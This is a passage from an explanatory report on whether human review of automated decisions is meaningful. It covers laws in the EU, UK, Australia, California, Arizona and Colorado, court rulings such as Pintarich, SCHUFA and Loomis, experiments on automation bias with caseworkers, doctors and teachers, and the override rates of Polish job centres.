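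These oversight duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, an EU benefits office must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

### Decisions reserved to a particular person

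A law can also name who must decide. Canada's directive for federal agencies, as Green quotes it, provides that in high-impact cases "the final decision must be made by a human". The US documents on risk assessment that he surveyed are less strict. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score to help screen calls about child neglect and abuse, stresses that supervisors have "full discretion" over the screening decisions. Arnold Ventures, which developed a pretrial risk score, stresses that judges need not follow it. Neither statement requires officials to look for reasons to disagree with the score.

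Recent state laws on health insurance are more specific about who must decide and what they must consider. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers software that insurers use to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", must make that decision after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

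Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The rule covers advice from junior staff as well as software, so it is harder for insurers to avoid by passing the software's recommendation through a nurse.

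An insurer could still let its software control the decisions. Suppose the insurer approves easy requests automatically and sends a medical director 300 proposed denials a day, each with a draft letter. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. She opens every file, glances at the diagnosis and signs. The insurer can then argue that she reviewed each case individually and relied on something besides the recommendation. A challenger could cite Arizona's requirement of independent judgement in response, but would have to prove that she didn't exercise any.

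California's list of what the physician must consider is easier to audit, because an auditor can check a log to see whether she opened the clinical history. But the insurer could have software summarise the history. If the summary omits the failed treatment that justifies a more expensive one, the physician may consider every item on the list and still reach the conclusion the software proposed. Requiring the reviewer to see the original records would partly solve this problem, but each case would take longer.

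Both laws focus on refusals, which makes sense if the main worry is that insurers use software to save money at patients' expense. As a result, the software can also determine which requests reach a doctor.

California's SB 947 applies a similar technique to discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the law, a person must corroborate the system's output before the employer acts on it.

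How much protection human review gives depends on where the supporting evidence comes from. Suppose warehouse software flags a worker as too slow, and a manager checks the scanner log. The log will show slow scans, because the software calculated the score from it. The manager has confirmed the calculation but not learned whether a blocked aisle or a faulty scanner caused the delay. A maintenance record or a conversation with the worker could reveal that. An employer that wants to keep the system in control will prefer the log, which is quicker to check and will nearly always match the software's score.

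### Rules that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

By contrast, section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, the head of the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions that the Secretary could make. A decision by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

The rule that a computer's decision counts as the Secretary's is a legal fiction, a statement that the law treats as true whether or not it is. Parliament gave the Secretary the power to decide, so without the rule a claimant or the department might argue that a computer's output was not a valid decision. The rule also prevents the department from disowning a wrong refusal by blaming the program, and lets the claimant challenge the refusal like any other decision of the Secretary.

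The Secretary's formal authority is therefore complete even if no person has seen the claim. An office can comply fully with this rule while the system determines every outcome, without an officer approving any of them. Section 6A requires the programs to be under the Secretary's control, but that is control over the software as a whole. The Secretary might supervise the programs by approving their rules, testing them and switching them off when they fail, without exercising judgement in any individual case.

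Australia's Migration Act has a similar deeming rule for computer decisions, but it also lets the minister substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program was not functioning correctly. That power would not cover a program that correctly applied a bad rule.

The advantage of deeming over a token reviewer is that the statute openly provides for automation. With a token reviewer, a claimant may believe that someone considered the evidence, and the officer may take the blame for an outcome she had no time to influence. But a claimant can't tell from a letter in the Secretary's name whether a person read the file, so most of this advantage is lost unless the department must also disclose when a program made the decision.

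In the UK, Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. These regulations could raise standards, for example by declaring that a reviewer who sees only the score is not meaningfully involved. They could also lower them. If regulations declared that one officer's approval of a batch of 400 recommendations was meaningful involvement, those decisions would no longer be solely automated in law, however little she had read.

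## How do courts and regulators tell a real human decision from a signature?

Courts and regulators cannot observe what a reviewer was thinking, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as what she looked at, how long she had and whether she was free to disagree. They also apply different tests, so the same reviewer can pass one and fail another. Some ask whether a person reached any conclusion at all, others whether the software's output had already determined the outcome, and others how thorough the person's review was.

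### A letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest. He received a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name offering to accept about A$839,000, described as including the interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015. He paid, and the tax office then asked for the rest of the interest. It explained that an officer had typed some details into a template, a computer had generated the letter, and nobody had decided to waive anything.

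Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They said a decision normally needs both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached a conclusion for it to express, so the taxpayer lost. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as machines take over work that officials used to do.

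The majority's rule lets an agency disown its software's mistakes and leave people who relied on them worse off. Deeming rules like section 6A of Australia's social security law prevent this in the areas they cover. The majority's rule is also very easy to satisfy when a person does take part. The benefits officer who approves 400 recommendations unread has probably reached a conclusion about each claim, even if it is only that the software is usually right.

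### A score that was already the decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice examined an earlier step in the decision process. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

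The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the decision properly, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

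A credit score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer has to approve the decision. The Court of Justice did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. It worked from the referring German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In a less clear case, a high rate of agreement between the score and the lender's decisions would not by itself settle whether Article 22 applies.

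### Evidence about the reviewer

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's employees had really made the decisions to close several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, but Uber said a specialist risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind the automated decisions. In a parallel case, it ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to give drivers information about their fraud scores and earnings profiles.

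Uber lost mainly because it offered too little evidence, and no other party could have supplied it. A driver can't find out how long an employee spent on the file, so a court that expected drivers to prove rubber-stamping would rarely find any.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities had already said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. In its earlier guidance on AI and data protection, first published in 2020 under the old Article 22, the ICO similarly expects reviewers to weigh a recommendation, consider other factors and avoid applying the recommendation routinely. The UK's statutory phrase, "meaningful human involvement", builds on the same idea.

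American courts have sometimes accepted much weaker evidence that a human made the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that a judge may consider such a score if the score does not determine the sentence and the judge gives other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required reports containing these scores to carry written warnings about the scores' limits.

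The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a criminal record and the judge had read about a drive-by shooting connected with the case. But people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge who had relied heavily on the score could sincerely have said the same thing. The requirement to give other reasons doesn't solve this, because most criminal files contain enough to justify a range of sentences.

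### Colorado's presumption

Colorado presumes that a system's output mattered and lets the organisation prove otherwise. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates software that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and education. The output must be more than a trivial (de minimis) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical and incidental uses aren't covered.

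Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a person review every output does not by itself exempt an organisation. The law firm adds that most tools will meet the test in practice, since there would otherwise be no reason to use them. The benefits officer's department would still be exempt. Although the Act covers public benefits, the state's Department of Law takes the view that it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

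An employer has duties to applicants when a tool's output materially influences its decision, but that influence does not make a rejection unlawful. The employer must tell applicants about the tool in advance, explain a rejection within 30 days, let applicants correct wrong data, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. An employer who proves that the output had no material influence has none of these duties.

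In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two versions of the test in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Both presumed influence if the output concerned the individual, was either seen by the decision-maker or used to screen what she saw, and was consistent with the outcome. They differed in how an organisation could rebut the presumption.

Under the first standard, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The organisation could show this with evidence that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgement before she could see the output, had never seen it, or had decided against it. It could also use a documented rule that it applied consistently, such as a minimum grade average, or other persuasive evidence of independent judgement.

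Under the second standard, a factor was de minimis if it was not "substantial". The organisation could show that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with it, and that she had the authority and subject knowledge to decide on that basis. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged this version easier for organisations to satisfy. It also reveals less about how much the factor influenced the decision. A manager who sees a low score, reads a CV with it in mind and finds reasons to reject the applicant could meet every condition.

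Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing disagreed most about cases in which the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some wanted the test to depend on whether the person relied on the output. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) says that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also wanted a narrower presumption.

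The Department adopted its rules on 19 November and kept the presumption. Staney (2026) quotes the main passages in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority and expertise to do so. Most of this comes from the second August standard. The adopted text adds a requirement found in neither August version, that the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. Like the first standard, it also counts a decision that went against the output as evidence.

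One change may bring more employers under the Act. In August the presumption arose only if the outcome matched the output. Neither Staney nor Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists a match among the triggers in the adopted rules. On their accounts, the presumption arises if the decision-maker reviewed the output, and an employer who departed from the output has to produce evidence of the departure.

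The rules are not final. The state's Attorney General must first issue an opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act. A court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the ruling on that motion. Nobody else can enforce these duties, because the Act gives applicants no new right to sue.

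### When an applicant asks for a human review

Colorado applies a separate, stricter test to the review that a rejected applicant can request. The statute requires the reviewer to be a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, must understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors, and must not "default to the system output".

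The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, explained how an organisation might meet these conditions. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. It must also record who the reviewer was, when they worked on the case, what evidence they had and why they reached their conclusion. The draft banned the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. According to Staney, the adopted rules keep that ban, along with deadlines of 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review.

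One of the draft's examples shows that an applicant can learn little from a review that meets these conditions. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This is reasonable if the threshold is sound, but the reviewer has confirmed only that the software applied it. The example is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence.

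In another example from the draft, software predicts that a tenant won't pay the rent, partly because of past violations of the rental agreement, and the landlord refuses to renew the lease. The tenant shows that an investigation had cleared him of some of those violations. Running the software again would be pointless because it can't take this into account, so the reviewer must consider the new evidence directly.

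The draft also treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. Like a high override rate, this is weak evidence because a reviewer can reverse decisions at random.

An organisation can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the relevant factors under the adopted rules, which include potential harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. The organisation must support a refusal with specific evidence. Even a thorough review may come too late for a job applicant, since an employer can easily fill a vacancy within 45 days.

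### One hiring manager under different tests

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants out of 100. A hiring manager sees that one applicant scored 41 and rejects him, though she was free to hire him. Before rejecting him, she might also have read his work sample, interviewed him for half an hour and kept notes. She might have done the same but kept no notes. Or she might have looked only at the score.

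Colorado's adopted rules contain nearly the same example. Staney reports that a manager who interviews every candidate and reviews their work samples is still subject to the presumption if she saw the scores. She can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, but she can't if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, use a different threshold. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

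The table applies each test to the manager's three versions. *Loomis* and *Pintarich* concern public authorities, so in those rows the table applies their reasoning to a case the rulings don't govern. The other answers are also predictions of how a court or regulator would probably see the facts.

| Test | Read, interviewed, kept notes | Read, interviewed, no notes | Looked only at the score |
|---|---|---|---|
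| *Pintarich*: did a person reach a conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
| *Loomis*: do other reasons support the result? | Yes | Yes, if she can state them | No |
| *SCHUFA*: did she draw strongly on the score? | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Amsterdam: was her part more than symbolic? | Yes | Yes, but hard to prove | No |
| UK: was her involvement meaningful? | Probably yes | Probably yes, but hard to prove | No |
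| California: was a person involved? | Yes, so the rules don't apply | Yes, but hard to prove | No, so the rules apply |
| Colorado: did the score materially influence the decision? | Presumed, but she can probably rebut it | Presumed, and hard to rebut | Yes |

The tests give fairly similar results for the manager who did nothing, except that under *Pintarich* even her glance at the score would probably count as a decision. The results differ more for the manager who worked carefully but kept no notes. She exercised exactly as much judgement as the first manager, but her employer may have to treat the decision as automated in some places and not in others.

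Under *SCHUFA*, a court could also reach a different conclusion about the careful manager if it looked at her decisions as a group. If she rejected 97 of the last 100 applicants who scored below 50, the court might find that she draws strongly on the score, however good her notes are. The company that supplies the scores might then be making automated decisions itself. But she might have rejected so many of those applicants simply because they were weak.

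### Independent judgement or good records?

A person needs time, information and authority to judge independently, so evidence that one of these was missing strongly suggests that the person didn't make a real decision. Having all three is much weaker evidence that they did, because a manager can spend half an hour looking for reasons to agree with an automated score.

Suppose the employer randomly divides 200 similar applicants with low scores into two groups of 100. In the first group the manager records her decision before she sees the score, and in the second she sees the score first. She spends half an hour on every applicant and writes careful notes. If she rejects 60 applicants in the first group and 85 in the second, seeing the score probably caused about 25 extra rejections. Her notes and timestamps would look much the same in both groups, and would probably satisfy most of the tests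 in the table.

Colorado's first August standard came closest to measuring this, because it counted a judgement recorded before the output was available. The adopted rules still give employers some reason to have managers decide first. If the manager never sees the score, and nobody uses it to screen applicants for her, there is little basis for applying the presumption. But employers often buy these tools to avoid reading every application, and under this arrangement someone would still have to read them all.

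The information a manager reviews can also come from software, as it could for the insurer's medical director. Colorado's statute exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If the manager spent her half hour reading such a summary, her employer could argue that she had independently reviewed substantial information besides the score.

Even so, a duty to keep records can change what people do. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although employers did track how fast recruiters worked. An employer that must show its managers had enough time may have to give them more, and a manager who must write down her reasons may realize she has none. But if the employer responds with a form that takes ten seconds to complete, its record of each rejection won't show whether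 anyone read the application.

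## What do experiments show about people reviewing automated advice?

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and controls who sees the automated advice, so the results can show effects of the advice that a reviewer's notes can't. Many of these experiments test for automation bias, which includes following a system's wrong advice and overlooking what the system misses.

The early work concerned aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Volunteers who used the computer missed events that it failed to announce and followed prompts that were wrong.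 Those who had only their instruments did better in both situations. But a NASA report from the same research programme, *Automation*, found that an aid improved performance across all events from 83.68% to 88.67% correct, which was about the aid's own reliability of 88%.

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen similarly found that even when people saw pretrial risk scores, their predictions about defendants were less accurate than the scores alone.

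### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the benefits officer's job. It tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits, who advise applicants but do not decide claims, on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question and averaged about 70%. The researchers had fixed the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

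Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions whatever its quality. On the 35 questions where some participants had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, since those whose chatbot was never wrong still scored only 65% on hard questions.

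On those 35 questions, suggestions would improve average accuracy as long as slightly more than a third of them were right. An office that measured only average accuracy could therefore conclude that a chatbot was helping even if most of its suggestions were wrong.

Doctors have taken part in similar trials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to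 NEJM Clinician. (A later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used much the same set-up to test a remedy.)

The gap between 84.9% and 73.3% combines the harm of deferring to bad advice with the loss of good advice. Even a doctor who spotted all three planted errors and diagnosed those cases unaided would have had less help than a doctor in the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so its results can't separate the two effects.

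Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without access to an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see it made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. So about 70% of the apparent deference would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance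 (P = .09).

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misrated most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

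### Is it the machine that people defer to?

People may follow advice simply because someone gave it. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers can present the same advice as coming from a person or a machine.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately inaccurate grade. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave revised marks that were 22% further from the objective mark than those of teachers who thought it came from a person. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference. If benefits officers behave the same way, they will leave a machine's wrongful refusals uncorrected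 more often than a colleague's, but will be no more likely to miss its wrongful payments.

In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with a human expert's and found no automation bias. They did find what they call selective adherence in a study of 904 citizens, who were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. This was equally true of advice from a human expert. A reviewer who does this could look independent because she overrides the system fairly often, while still letting through the decisions that most need checking.

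Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the pattern again in a study of 1,345 civil servants. They ran the study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination, so it's hard to know whether officials are generally less selective than citizens.

In a résumé-screening experiment, 528 participants followed biased AI hiring recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The experiment tested whether people follow a biased system, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow a machine more readily than a person. Both results can be true, since people may follow biased advice from either source.

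### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors could change each answer after seeing the one from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

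The doctor's choice between their own first answer and CORA's mattered in 219 of those decisions, where exactly one of the two was right.

| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right, doctor's first answer wrong** | 110 (error corrected) | 61 (under-reliance) |
| **Advice wrong, doctor's first answer right** | 17 (over-reliance) | 31 (right answer kept) |

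Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The doctors did both at similar rates. They accepted about 64% of the right advice and rejected about 65% of the wrong advice.

They rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these 219 cases, an override rate of 42%, and ended up with 78 wrong answers. If the 92 rejected answers had included all 48 wrong ones and only 44 right ones, they would have made 44 mistakes. If all 92 had been right answers, they would have made 140. The override rate would be 42% in all three situations, so a manager who knows only the rate can't tell whether to urge staff to trust the system more or less.

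The citations made the doctors better at accepting good advice but worse at rejecting bad advice. When CORA was right, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they judged that at least one source supported it, compared with 34% if no source seemed to. When CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Still, these doctors were misled even though they had read the sources, which is a different failure from approving advice without checking it.

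### People who resist good advice

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when avoiding it is the wrong choice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites that paper, but its own experiment only partly supports the idea. In the published version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report that the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions had no meaningful effect on how well people reviewed later ones. People's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted wrong suggestions more often.

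Beck and colleagues also found that people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value, which fits the earlier point about the burden of disagreeing. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. This result fits poorly with models in which reviewers check more when they are paid to, though a larger bonus might have worked.

Professionals can undervalue a machine's advice even if they haven't seen the machine fail. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, though contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although two readings of the same image can easily share a mistake.

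People can be more willing to use automated advice when they can change it. Sele and Chugunova ran an experiment, summarised in their Oxford Law Blogs post *Putting a Human in the Loop*, in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted other people's maths results from short profiles. The students chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from other people. The two estimates were nearly identical for each profile, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust it.

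The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Although students were free to correct the model, they were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Adding a human reviewer could therefore make a system more popular but lead to worse decisions. However, the students had no special knowledge of the people in the profiles, and a reviewer with information the model lacked might have improved its predictions.

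### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Human review might still be worthwhile if the person and the machine made different mistakes and each caught the other's. To see whether this happens, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

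The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team's experiments, run with the same interface and the same kind of participants, show both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

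Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Participants knew enough about birds to see when the AI was wrong. With hotel reviews they did barely better than chance, so when they disagreed with the AI they were usually wrong. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the analysis shows only a correlation. If true, it would weaken the case for human review, because organisations tend to buy systems for tasks that the systems do better than their staff.

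Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the results were much the same. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and there the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the extraction may contain errors. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but an officer reviewing a finished recommendation does not divide the work that way.

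Medical trials fit this pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 in a trial on managing patients' care scored higher than doctors without it but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone, and a 2026 trial of diagnosis had a similar result. The counts from the CORA study imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, and doctors who could consult it 82.6%. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in work on whether social science results can be reproduced. Giving people more of the work produced better results, and people with AI assistance did not do detectably better than people alone.

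The relevant comparison depends on what the law allows. If a benefits department must have an officer decide each claim, its realistic choice is between an officer with the system and an officer without it. In the experiments, people on average did better with a system than without one. If the department may automate the decision, it also has to ask whether the officer's overrides do more good than harm.

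### Short tasks, low stakes and chosen error rates

These results come mostly from people who had little chance to learn how the system fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. In the ten papers that included feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do slightly better than whichever of them did better alone (g = 0.12). In the rest, they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither estimate clearly differs from zero. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better joint performance when people also got feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't.

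None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so feedback may not be the cause. Seeing results also does not always help. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which doctors treated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified by their sensitivity to a fictitious treatment. The treatment did nothing, and the doctors failed to notice even when they saw evidence that their patients had not healed. Longer use may also make people less careful. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and later missed even obvious errors.

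Participants often have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, as they did in all four studies that found none. The mammography and CORA results show that experts can be biased too, but those experts were also answering test cases that affected no patient.

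One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, though such a test could easily miss a few bad diagnoses that doctors had copied.

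The error rate that experimenters choose also has a large effect on the result. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to study. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained one, as did 30% of the later mammograms. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with a real model's predictions, which were wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Only 12 observations, a tenth of the model's mistakes and 0.2% of the total, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. If the model had been wrong 30% of the time and the pathologists had been equally susceptible, 3% of observations would have met that definition.

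People's susceptibility to wrong advice may depend on how often they encounter it. A doctor who sees errors in three of six cases has good reason to stay suspicious, while a pathologist who sees one in every 44 may stop looking for them. Trials with many planted errors could therefore overstate the total harm a good system does while understating how likely a person is to follow it when it is wrong.

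## What happens in workplaces and public offices where a person has the final word?

Reviewers in working offices have real caseloads and managers, but outsiders seldom know the right answer in each case. Researchers and reporters have to use override rates, review times, leaked records and interviews to infer who or what controlled the decisions.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's public job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The program scored the answers to 24 questions, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor collected the other 16 in an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third profile, about one in three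 of those profiled, lost access to most programmes and had no right of appeal.

Counsellors could change the profile the program assigned, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures. About half (49.3%) had used the option at least once, so many knew how. They rarely changed profiles even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

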